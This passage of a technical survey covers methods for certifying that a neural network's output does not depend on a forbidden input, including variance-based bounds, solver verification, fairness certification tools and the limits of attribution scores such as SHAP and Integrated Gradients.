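The table also relies on the true output variance, which nobody knows exactly for a real model. Overestimating the variance makes the limit too low, so a fully certified limit on the index also needs a guaranteed lower bound on the output variance. A certified response to a required input can supply that bound. Kucherenko and Iooss prove that if the slope in a uniform input is at least m in size everywhere, that input contributes at least m²/12 to the output variance. The slope in the evidence is 1 in all three functions, so their output variance is at least 1/12. The last column's method then gives a certified limit of 0.01 for A and exactly 1 for C, so it rules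 out nothing for C.

We can do better by splitting the output variance into two parts, the numerator of the cue's total index and the variance that remains after averaging the output over the cue. Averaging over the cue doesn't reduce the minimum slope in the evidence, so the second part is at least m²/12. If the first part is at most U, then

T ≤ U / (U + m²/12)

For C, U is 1/12 and the certified limit falls from 1 to 0.5. The tester can lower the limit further by dividing the wording's range into ten equal strips and bounding the cue's slope separately in each. This reduces U to 0.44/12 and the limit to 0.31, compared with a true index of 0.25. If the requirement limits the variance that the cue contributes, rather than its share, the tester needs only U to certify it.

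### Why rare steep behaviour ruins the limit

Suppose the output is flat until the top δ of the cue's range, where it rises linearly by 1. The slope is 1/δ with probability δ, so the average squared slope is 1/δ² × δ = 1/δ. The variance from this rise is about δ/3, because few cue values reach it. As δ shrinks, the trigger gets rarer, the variance tends to zero, and the average squared slope tends to infinity. Halving δ roughly halves the true index and doubles the derivative-based limit on it.

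B has δ = 0.002, and its limit is about 76,000 times its index. Dividing the cue's range into pieces helped with the largest change, but it doesn't help here because the average squared slope really is 500.

The measure is also unreliable for comparing inputs or models. Average squared slope ranks the models' dependence on the cue in the order B, C, A, with B far above C, while the total index gives the order C, A, B. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can differ greatly for highly non-linear models.

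### Weighted inequalities

A steep slope near the end of an input's range separates only a few values from the rest, so it adds less variance than the same slope in the middle. A weighted inequality takes this into account by multiplying the squared slope by a weight that depends on the input's value. For a uniform cue, the standard version is

T ≤ E[½ c(1 − c)(∂f/∂c)²] / Var(f)

Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, show that this weighted limit is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the input for every setting of the other inputs, whereas the unweighted limit is about 22% too high. A and C both have this form, so their limits become 0.0099 and 0.25. B's limit falls from 600 to 3 because its trigger lies at the end of the range, but 3 is still uninformative. If the output instead rose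 by 1 and fell back as the cue went from 0.499 to 0.501, the true index would again be 0.0079, but the weighted limit would be about 3,000 and the unweighted limit about 2,400.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, construct a weight from any suitable curve that always rises or always falls. The resulting limit is exact if the output follows that curve as the input varies, up to a shift and a scaling that may depend on the other inputs. They give formulas for uniform, exponential and normal inputs, including truncated versions of the last two. They also cover generalized Cauchy and Pareto inputs, whose extreme values are too common for any unweighted inequality to hold.

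The curve can also come from data. One test model multiplies five factors, each of which rises with the fourth power of one input. The most influential input has a total index of 0.64. The unweighted limit on that index is 2.07, and the standard weight lowers it to 0.99, which is barely informative. A weight fitted to 150 runs of the model gave a much more accurate limit. In a model of river flooding, the method did poorly for the effect of a dyke's height on its maintenance cost, probably because that effect changes direction.

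For B, a weight built from a rising curve that closely copies the trigger would bring the limit down to almost 0.0079, but a tester would have to know about the trigger to choose that curve. If the tester chooses the wrong curve, the limit still holds but is loose, provided the weighted average of the squared slopes is certified.

These results all assume independent inputs. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, relaxes this by allowing inputs to depend on each other within blocks, as long as the blocks are independent. The inequalities cover Liouville distributions (such as the Dirichlet, for proportions that add up to 1) and elliptical distributions (such as the multivariate normal). They also cover inputs with other individual distributions if a Gaussian, t or Clayton copula (a standard formula for dependence) links them.

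In the flood model with Gaussian copulas, the weighted limits were tighter than the unweighted ones for every block and both outputs. With Clayton copulas, the limits were inaccurate for the block containing river flow and friction. Dyke height remained difficult in both cases. Each limit applies to a whole block, so it doesn't separate an input from its proxies. If sex and occupation are correlated, they belong in the same block, and a limit on their joint index could be high only because the model legitimately uses occupation.

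### Lower limits from the same waves

The waves in the derivation can also show that an input matters. Each wave accounts for a definite part of the variance, so adding up the first few gives a lower limit on the total index. Poincaré chaos expansions use this idea, with waves suited to each input's distribution. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) estimates the heights of the waves from the model's derivatives. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) shows how to compute the weighted derivative measure from the same heights, so one expansion can provide both upper and lower limits.

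For C, the cue's first wave and its interaction with the wording together give a lower limit of 0.246 on an index of 0.25. For B, the first wave gives a lower limit of only 0.00002, and capturing most of the index would take hundreds of waves. When the heights are estimated from a sample, these limits also have sampling error.

### A small share does not limit the worst case

Gentle slopes guarantee a small variance share, but the converse is false. If B's trigger occupied only the top millionth of the cue's range, the cue's variance share would be about 0.000004, but the steepest slope would be a million and the cue could still change the output by 1.

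A steep slope can also be harmless. In the function e + 0.001 sin(2,000,000πc), the cue has an index of about 0.000006 and a slope that exceeds 6,000, but changing the cue can never change the output by more than 0.002. The index is tiny in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Combining a small share with a certified maximum slope M does limit the worst case. Suppose the cue's effect is the same whatever the other inputs are, and let D be the largest change it can cause. The output can't move faster than M, so its highest and lowest values must be at least D/M apart on the cue's range. The stretch between them contributes a variance of at least D³/(12M). Therefore

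D ≤ (12 M T Var(f))^(1/3)

For A this gives 0.1, which is exact. For B it gives 1.6, while the true value is 1 and the maximum slope alone gives 500. If the tester has only the conservative sampling limit on B's index, about 0.30 from 10,000 rows, the bound is 5.3 with 95% confidence. When the cue interacts with other inputs, a large change could be confined to rare combinations of them, so the tester would also need to bound how quickly the cue's effect changes with those inputs.

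## Proving that an input cannot change a decision

Exact verification compares outputs directly, so it can handle both categorical inputs, such as sex, and yes-or-no decisions, which slope bounds don't suit. The tester runs two copies of the network on inputs that differ only in the forbidden part, and uses a solver to search for a pair whose outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the forbidden input can't change the output for anyone.

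### Two copies of the same network

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) calls the combination a product network. It has two copies of the original network, with the same weights and no connections between them, and a final layer that computes the absolute difference between their outputs. Because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), the final layer also consists of ReLUs. An ordinary ReLU verifier can therefore answer a question about pairs of inputs to the original network by treating it as a question about single inputs to this larger network.

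The solver starts with an easier problem. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The solver replaces the exact rule y = max(0, z) with three linear conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These allow every true value of y and some false ones. If no violation exists under these looser conditions, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound until it finds a proof or a real violation. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network twice.

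Function B can be checked by hand because each copy has one ReLU, so there are only four cases. If both ReLUs are off, the outputs are equal. If only the first is on, the outputs differ by 500(c − 0.998), which is at most 1, and the same bound holds if only the second is on. If both are on, the two cue values differ by at most 0.002, so the outputs differ by at most 1. The largest possible change is therefore 1.

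When the forbidden input is a category, the tester sets it to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The function e + 1 − |2c − 1|, for which the slope bound was 2, then gives the same output in both copies.

Other requirements need only a different query to the solver. To check whether a decision can change, the solver looks for two outputs on opposite sides of the threshold. To check monotonicity, the second copy of the model receives stronger evidence and the solver looks for a lower output. To check that the output rises by at least m, the solver looks for a rise smaller than m.

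### How hard the question is

Wurm proves that non-interference, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof lists which ReLUs are on in each copy of the network, and a linear program then finds a pair of inputs that violates the property. "Complete" means that a fast method for any one of these problems would yield a fast method for every problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

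The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of m clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm's network has one input z for each variable and works as follows:

1. For "a is true", it computes 2(z − 1/2) and clips the result to between 0 and 1. For "a is false", it does the same with 2(1/2 − z).
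2. For each clause, it adds the three resulting numbers and clips the sum at 1.
3. It adds up the clauses to get a total M, and outputs g = max(0, M − (m − 1)).

When every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a larger M than the nearest zeros and ones. So if the puzzle has no solution, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it has a solution, g is 1 at that solution and 0 where all the inputs are 1/2.

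If every input is forbidden, non-interference requires g to be constant, and g is constant exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for non-interference would therefore be a fast way to solve such puzzles. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only about 1,200 units.

For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and changes the output to max(0, g − t). If g is always 0, the output is always 0 and never decreases. If g is positive at some input, raising t from 0 to g there lowers the output from g to 0.

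These results describe the worst case, and many real networks are far easier to verify. They also assume exact arithmetic. Wurm notes that rounding changes the problem rather than approximating it, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not cover a decision that depends on a rounding error. For networks with smooth S-shaped units, verifying monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers.

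Searching for an unknown backdoor is harder still. The tester must determine whether there is a trigger that forces one class for all images carrying it, which puts a "there is" in front of the "for all". Wurm places this problem one level above co-NP when the trigger's pixels come from a finite set of values. If a region of the image should be irrelevant, the tester can avoid this search there by proving that the decision never depends on that region. A network that passes can't have a trigger there, unless it already gives every image the same class.

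### A tolerance instead of equality

The evidence partly supports Wurm's view that trained networks fail exact non-interference. Kim and colleagues found violations in all 32 trained networks they checked, even though they compared decisions, which change less often than scores. But in some of these networks the violations affected only about 2% of possible inputs, and Khedr and Shoukry trained a network that passed completely on one data set. A network that never receives the forbidden input passes automatically, though it may still use proxies for it. Wurm also expects violations to be negligible, but those that Kim and colleagues found changed the network's decision.

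Wurm's alternative compares two populations, such as all possible men and all possible women. For every output that a member of one population can get, some member of the other must get an output within a distance δ. This requirement also has a "for all" followed by a "there is", so it belongs one level above co-NP. Wurm conjectures that it is among the hardest problems at that level.

Comparing populations can miss serious faults. Suppose the output is e, the amount of evidence, when the cue is 0 and 1 − e when the cue is 1. Both populations get every output from 0 to 1, so they pass with δ = 0. But for someone with no evidence (e = 0), changing the cue from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1.

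A pointwise tolerance, which limits the change in output to τ for each pair of inputs, catches this fault. Checking it seems to be co-NP-complete, like checking exact non-interference. Wurm does not state this result, but it can be derived from the paper's lemmas. The requirement contains only "for all" quantifiers, and two linear inequalities can express that a difference is at most τ in size. By Wurm's lemma, every requirement of this form is in co-NP. The problem is also co-NP-hard, because g is either 0 everywhere or takes both values 0 and 1, so for any τ below 1 it meets the tolerance exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

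Wurm asks whether any requirement between exact non-interference and the population comparison is both meaningful for trained models and decidable at the lower level. The pointwise tolerance appears to qualify. Exact non-interference implies the pointwise tolerance, which implies the population comparison with δ = τ when the populations differ only in the forbidden input.

### How many decisions an input can change

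Because one counterexample is enough to fail a network, the result is the same whether the protected attribute changes the decision for one applicant in a million or for half of them. Kim and colleagues therefore certify a share of the inputs. They take a region of the input space and use bound propagation twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. If both output ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, the attribute can't change the decision for anyone in the region. If they lie on opposite sides, it changes the decision for everyone there. If either range crosses the threshold, Kim and colleagues split the region along the attribute with the largest product of gradient and range, then repeat the process on each part.

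The bank that uses function A approves anyone whose output is 1/2 or more. Everyone with evidence of at least 0.5 is approved whatever the cue, so the first split, at 0.5, certifies half of all evidence values. The next split, at 0.25, certifies another quarter, because outputs for evidence below 0.25 never exceed 0.35. A third, at 0.375, raises the total to 87.5%. Further splits bring the total closer to 90% but never above it, because the cue can change the decision for the remaining tenth.

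In function B, a cue of 1 gets everyone approved, so the cue can change the decision whenever the evidence is below 0.5. In function C, the cue can move the output up or down by as much as |w − 1/2|, enough to change the decision for half of all combinations of evidence and wording.

| Function | Decision changes when a random cue value replaces another | Some change of cue would change the decision |
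|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3% | 10% |
| B | 0.15% | 50% |
| C | 17% | 50% |

If applicants can choose their own cue, B is five times as bad as A, even though random testing makes B look the safest of the three.

Kim and colleagues tested networks trained on four data sets: Bank (responses to a bank's marketing), German (credit risk), Adult (income), and Compas (risk of reoffending).

| Data set and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Share of inputs certified | Time |
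|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

The largest networks were not the hardest to analyze, probably because the number of attributes to split matters more than the number of neurons. Compas has only 6 attributes, while Adult has 13. In the Compas networks, the method resolved nearly every region and proved that race changes the decision for 1.8–2.7% of inputs. In the other networks, the uncertified inputs are undecided, because the method stops splitting a small region as soon as random sampling finds a violation in it. An Adult network with 19% of inputs certified could therefore be fair to many of the remaining 81%.

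An earlier tool, Fairify, encodes the network exactly for a logic solver. It certified less than 1% of the inputs for every Adult network in about half an hour. On a German network with 9 neurons and 435 trillion possible applicants, it certified 3% in 8 minutes, while the newer method certified 58% in 7 seconds. Neither method calculates the exact share of fair decisions in general. Wurm expects that problem to be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

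### Following the difference through the network

Separate output ranges work well for checking decisions but badly for checking tolerances. In function A, outputs run from 0 to 1 when the cue is 0 and from 0.1 to 1.1 when it is 1. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the cue changes the output by at most 1.1, although the change is always 0.1. The bound is loose because the ranges leave out the fact that the evidence is the same in both copies.

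*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the difference between the two copies at every neuron. It aims to verify global robustness, meaning that whenever each input differs by at most ε between the copies, the outputs differ by at most δ. To check a forbidden input this way, a tester would set the allowed difference to zero for every other input.

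If a ReLU's input is larger by Δ in the first copy than in the second, its output is larger by between 0 and Δ. But when Δ could be positive or negative, straight-line bounds on the output difference are loose. If Δ ranges from −1 to 1, the bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1/2 in either direction when Δ is 0, even though the true difference is 0. Fukuda and colleagues remove this error by treating positive and negative Δ as separate cases. Trying every split would take too long, so they use the solver's equations to estimate which split will tighten the final bound most.

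The method solved more of the 817 test problems than methods that split individual ReLUs into on and off cases, and it was faster. The problems involved aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

The new splits can't settle every case, however. In the earlier example of two cancelling ReLUs, e + max(0, c − 1/2) − max(0, c − 1/2), splitting each ReLU into on and off was enough for a proof, but splitting only on the sign of Δ still allows one ReLU to change by the full amount while the other doesn't change, so the bound stays at 1. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that their method is incomplete, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the network violates the requirement.

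### Training networks that pass

If an ordinary network fails, developers can train one that is easier to certify. Khedr and Shoukry add to the training objective a penalty equal to a guaranteed upper bound on the difference between the two copies. Their networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, or 30 for the German data. In these results, two people count as similar if they differ only in the sensitive attribute. The Law data concern law students.

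| Data set | Groups certified, ordinary training | Groups certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Compas | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

Each group contains all inputs that share one combination of categories, and a single violation disqualifies the whole group. The percentages therefore cannot be compared with those of Kim and colleagues, who count the certified part of a region even if an adjacent part fails.

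Khedr and Shoukry also tried a stricter rule, under which similar people may differ slightly in numerical attributes too. One Adult network passed 89% of the checks around its training data, but only 6.6% of groups passed over the whole input space. They conclude that local checks miss violations far from the data. But the stricter rule itself may explain part of the gap. If a person must get the same decision as anyone slightly older, small steps in age link the youngest applicant to the oldest, so applicants of every age must get the same decision. When numerical attributes vary continuously, a group passes only if its decision doesn't depend on any of them. A tolerance on the score doesn't have this consequence, because small permitted changes in the score can add up.

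Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained network. They begin with random weights near zero and use Fairify to prove that this untrained network is fair, which took 2 to 38 minutes for each of six data sets. During training they sometimes replace the sensitive attribute with a random value, choosing the probability so that the updates should, on average, introduce no dependence on that attribute.

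The first step is sound but easy. The untrained network for the Adult data was 75.4% accurate, about what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone, and a constant model is always fair. The second step doesn't prove the result for every input, because the argument approximates each update by a straight line and concerns its expected effect, while a real update depends on a finite sample. Suppose the output includes a term θs, where s is the sensitive attribute, coded as −1 or 1, and θ starts at zero. If θ changes by zero on average but ends at 0.001, exact non-interference fails. Zhang and Sun also derive a bound on the probability that an update exceeds a given size, which would be unnecessary if the update were always zero.

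They still did well in tests. Changing the sensitive attribute of every person in the test data changed no decisions on any data set. With ordinary training, changing gender in the Law data changed 74% of decisions. Accuracy was within about half a percentage point of ordinary training except on Compas, where it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the Adult data took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training. But finding no changed decisions among the roughly 4,500 people in the Law test set shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.07% of similar people would get a different decision. For the 200 people in the German test set, the limit is 1.5%.

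*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) verifies the trained network, but changes its design to make this feasible. A large network produces a list of numbers, and two much simpler functions of the same input give a lower and an upper limit for each. The model clips the numbers to these limits and takes a weighted sum. The solver can then ignore the large network and check that any numbers within the limits would meet the requirement. During training, the solver repeatedly searches for pairs that violate the requirement, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to remove them.

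Every network they report ended with a proof that it had no violations anywhere in the input space. For fairness, they limited how much race could change the output. The networks had two layers of 32 neurons, and the limiting functions had one layer of 4. On Compas, the tolerances ranged from 0.2 to 1 in log-odds. A tolerance of 1 allows race to move a predicted probability from 38% to 62%. On the Law data, the tolerances ranged from 1 to 5. A tolerance of 5 allows a move from 8% to 92%, so a certificate at that level guarantees very little.

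A certificate for the score also covers, with no extra computation, every decision whose log-odds are further from the threshold than the tolerance. Francobaldi and colleagues used this in a test where the model had to recognise the digit zero even if every pixel had changed slightly. Classifying and certifying the test images took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for a method that computes bounds for each image. But as the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of images that the model both classified correctly and certified fell from 97.6% to 90.6%. A model that always answered "not zero" would achieve about the same as the lower figure, because only about one digit in ten is a zero.

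The design probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The solver lets the two copies take any values within the limits, even when their inputs are identical. Certifying a tolerance of τ therefore requires the gap between the limits to be narrow enough that the large network can move the output by at most τ. Monotonicity allows no decrease, so by the same argument the gap must be zero and the simple functions alone determine the output. All the networks passed in nine monotonicity tests on artificial data with a single input.

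### Sufficient explanations for a single decision

Even if a network fails certification as a whole, a tester can often prove that a particular decision didn't depend on a forbidden input. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision when they are held at their actual values, however the other features vary. Scores from attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't provide this guarantee.

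Suppose function A approves an applicant with evidence of 0.6. The evidence alone is a sufficient explanation, because the output can't fall below 0.6 whatever the cue and wording are. The bank also approves an applicant with evidence of 0.45 and a cue of 0.9, which give an output of 0.54. Here the evidence alone isn't sufficient, because a cue of 0 would lower the output to 0.45. The explanation must include both the evidence and the cue, which proves that this decision depended on the cue.

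Solvers usually find an explanation by elimination. They start with every feature fixed, then let one feature at a time vary and check whether the decision could change. If it could, they fix that feature again; otherwise they leave it free. Each check needs only one copy of the network, because the decision that must stay the same is already known. No feature can be dropped from the final explanation, although a different explanation might be smaller.

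Elimination takes one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. At 10 seconds per query, that would take more than two hours. Freeing features in groups can reduce the number of queries. If a group can vary together without changing the decision, so can any part of it, so binary search can find the next feature in the list that must stay fixed. If only 20 of the 784 pixels must stay fixed, about 200 queries are enough. Faster checks can also replace many of the exact queries. Bound propagation may prove that the decision cannot change, and a quick search may find an input that changes it, so the exact solver is needed only when both fail.

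The order of elimination affects which explanation the solver returns. Suppose function B approves an applicant with evidence of 0.6 and a cue of 1. The evidence alone guarantees approval, and so does the cue alone, because function B approves everyone with a cue of 1. A solver that frees the cue first returns the evidence as the explanation, and one that frees the evidence first returns the cue. The second explanation exposes the trigger, but it doesn't show that the cue was necessary here, because the bank would have approved an applicant with evidence of 0.6 whatever the cue.

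To check a forbidden input, the tester should therefore free it first while keeping every other input fixed. This takes one query and gives a definite answer for that person. The rest of the elimination extends the certificate to everyone who shares the features that remain fixed. In function A, for example, the explanation "evidence of 0.6" covers every applicant with that much evidence, whatever their cue and wording.

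## Attribution scores and what a zero score shows

Attribution methods, which score each input feature for its contribution to one output, mostly need far less computation than a solver, so people use them on networks much too large to verify. A score near zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, even if the score is exact, but users often assume it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials that made this assumption when it concluded that eligibility criteria with scores close to zero had no effect on the survival results.

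### Three ways to score a feature

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ of the output in feature j at the input x.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line. The tester chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image or a row of zeros, and the score of feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, taken from α = 0 to 1

SHAP uses a whole distribution as its baseline, usually the training data. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and the rest are random. With d features, the SHAP score of feature j is

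Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. Like a Shapley effect, this is an average over every order of fixing the features, but it averages changes in the expected output instead of shares of the variance.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are popular partly because of their mathematical properties. Both are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the baseline output (for SHAP, the average output). Both are linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both also give zero to a feature that the model doesn't use. The gradient is linear and gives zero to unused features, but it isn't complete.

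Take an applicant with evidence e = 0.7, cue c = 0.5 and wording w = 0.5. The baseline is zero for Integrated Gradients and the uniform distribution for SHAP. The cue's scores are:

| Function | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Largest change the cue can cause for this applicant | Largest change for any applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 1 | 1 |
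| C | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each method gives a zero for at least one function, although all three functions depend on the cue. In A, the SHAP score is zero because this applicant's cue is average. In B, the slope is zero along the whole line from the baseline to this applicant, including at the applicant, because the line stops at c = 0.5 and the trigger starts at 0.998. The SHAP score for B is negative because the trigger adds 0.001 to the average output when the cue is random, and fixing the cue at 0.5 removes that amount. Yet raising the cue never lowers the output.

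In C, the cue has no effect on this applicant, because the interaction vanishes when w is 0.5. Integrated Gradients still gives the cue a score of −0.25. Along the line from the baseline, c and w both equal 0.5α, so the slope in the cue is α − 1. That slope averages −0.5, and multiplying it by the cue's change of 0.5 gives −0.25. If the baseline wording were 1 instead of 0, the score would be +0.25, and if it were 0.5, the score would be 0. The baseline matters just as much in B, where a baseline cue of 1 would change the score from 0 to −1 and expose the trigger.

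### An unused feature and a zero score

If a model doesn't use a feature, its slope is zero everywhere and fixing it never changes the expected output, so all three scores are zero. The converse is false, as the table shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists as a desirable property that a feature that changes the prediction must get a non-zero score. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this property in general, since B's cue can change the output by 1 and still gets zero. Completeness guarantees a feature a non-zero score only when the input differs from the baseline in that feature alone and the two outputs differ.

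An unused feature always gets a score of zero, so an exact non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. The score of −0.25 in C therefore refutes non-interference, although the cue can't affect this applicant. This rule holds for SHAP as defined above, but not for a version that draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. Like Shapley effects, that version can give a non-zero score to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

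"Unused" can also mean three different things, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish in *Null importance*: the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere, it doesn't depend on the feature in some region around x, or its slope in the feature is zero at x. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. For our applicant, B meets the second condition and C meets only the third. Neither meets the first, which is non-interference.

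A tester can get closer to that condition by looking at a feature's scores across many inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether the variance of a feature's SHAP score over the whole input distribution is zero. When the inputs are independent, the pieces of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so this variance is zero exactly when the feature's total Sobol index is zero. In C, for example, SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved, so the cue's score is (c − 1/2)(w − 1/2), which is zero for our applicant but not for most others.

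As with Sobol indices, an estimate can miss a rare trigger. If the tester of B estimates the average output from 100 random inputs, there is an 82% chance that none of them has a cue above 0.998. In that case, our applicant's estimated SHAP score is zero instead of −0.001.

Exact scores can also fail when every feature has only two values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give this example:

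| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First feature = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Changing only the first feature raises the output to 1.5, while changing only the second has no effect. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the SHAP score is 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The first feature's score is 0 because fixing it at 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 when the second is not fixed, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when the second is also fixed at 1, and these two changes cancel.

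Létoffé and colleagues propose "corrected SHAP scores", based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. For example, a set could have the value 1 if it is a sufficient explanation and 0 if it isn't. The first feature would then score 1 and the second 0. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, so a feature's contributions are never negative and can't cancel out. A score of zero therefore proves that changing the feature alone can't change this prediction. But computing these values exactly requires solver queries that attribution methods usually avoid.

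### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond a few examples. They ask whether a tester who sees only the scores can tell how the output responds to a feature near a given input, such as whether the output stays flat or rises as the cue increases from 0.4 to 0.6.

Consider a model e + h(c), where h is any function of the cue. By linearity, the cue gets the same score as it would in the one-input model h(c). By completeness, that score must be

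h(0.5) − E[h(c)]

This holds for every complete and linear method that uses the same baseline. The score compares the value of h at one point with its average, and neither determines the slope at 0.5.

Now let h be 0 at c = 0.5, and let its slope between 0.4 and 0.6 be 1, −1 or 0. In all three cases, let h be constant below 0.4 and have slope −6.25 above 0.6. Its average over the uniform distribution is then −0.5, so the cue's score is 0.5 whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the applicant. If the slope above 0.6 is b instead, the score is −0.08b, so we can choose b to give any score, including zero.

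The theorem expresses this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output is flat near the applicant, and the alternative is that it rises. Specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the description. Suppose the tester rejects the null hypothesis with probability q after seeing a score of 0.5. The flat model and the rising model both have that score, so specificity is at most 1 − q and sensitivity is at most q. Their sum is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

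The theorem requires two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline distribution outside the region of interest. The set of possible models must also include functions like the ones above, which bend sharply outside that region. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem would still apply if the models' slope were limited, because the proof also works with functions that obey such a limit.

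The argument fails for linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a method is complete, linear and gives unused features a score of zero, its score for a feature in a linear model must equal the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. A tester can recover the slope by dividing the score by that distance. In A, though, the applicant's cue is exactly average, so its distance from the SHAP baseline is zero and the score is zero whatever the slope.

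The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour at x. The gradient correctly indicates whether the output responds to a small enough change, but how small the change must be depends on the model. For our applicant in B, the zero gradient is reliable until the cue has risen by 0.498.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight data sets. Five of the data sets were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish), and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature raised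 the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over nearby points), and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby points). On images, every method was close to random guessing.

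The results on direction partly reflect how the researchers interpreted the scores. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score exceeded some threshold. Under SHAP, this rule can fail even for a linear model. In function A, evidence of 0.7 gets a score of 0.2 and evidence of 0.3 gets −0.2, although more evidence raises the output in both cases. The researchers chose the rule because published applications use the scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice. The results on sensitivity are stronger evidence against the scores themselves, because the rule for predicting sensitivity used only the size of the scores.

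### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many edited inputs instead. Suppose that moving the cue somewhere within a range of width δ changes the output by at least ε, and that the slope in the cue is never more than L. The output can't jump, so it must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least ε/L. A random query lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ), so n queries all miss it with probability at most

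(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the model doesn't use the cue, no query ever gives a false alarm.

The published formula has 2ε in place of ε. This is correct if the output rises to a peak and falls again within the range, but in B the peak is at the end of the range, so only one side of it lies within the range. With L = 500, ε = 1 and a cue that can rise from 0.5 to 1, each query has a 0.4% chance of revealing the trigger. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 750 queries, while the published formula gives about 370.

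They also consider ten features at once, in a model with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would usually be enough to detect a 1% change in output when each feature can change by 5%. But a peak in the corner of the region would have only one side in each of the ten dimensions, so detecting it could take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many queries.

If the slope limit L is certified, evenly spaced queries make the search a proof. For one applicant in B, querying 2,500 evenly spaced cue values determines the output to within 0.1 at every cue value. Without a slope limit, no finite number of queries would be enough, because a trigger could always fit between two queried values.

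### Changing the baseline or the rules

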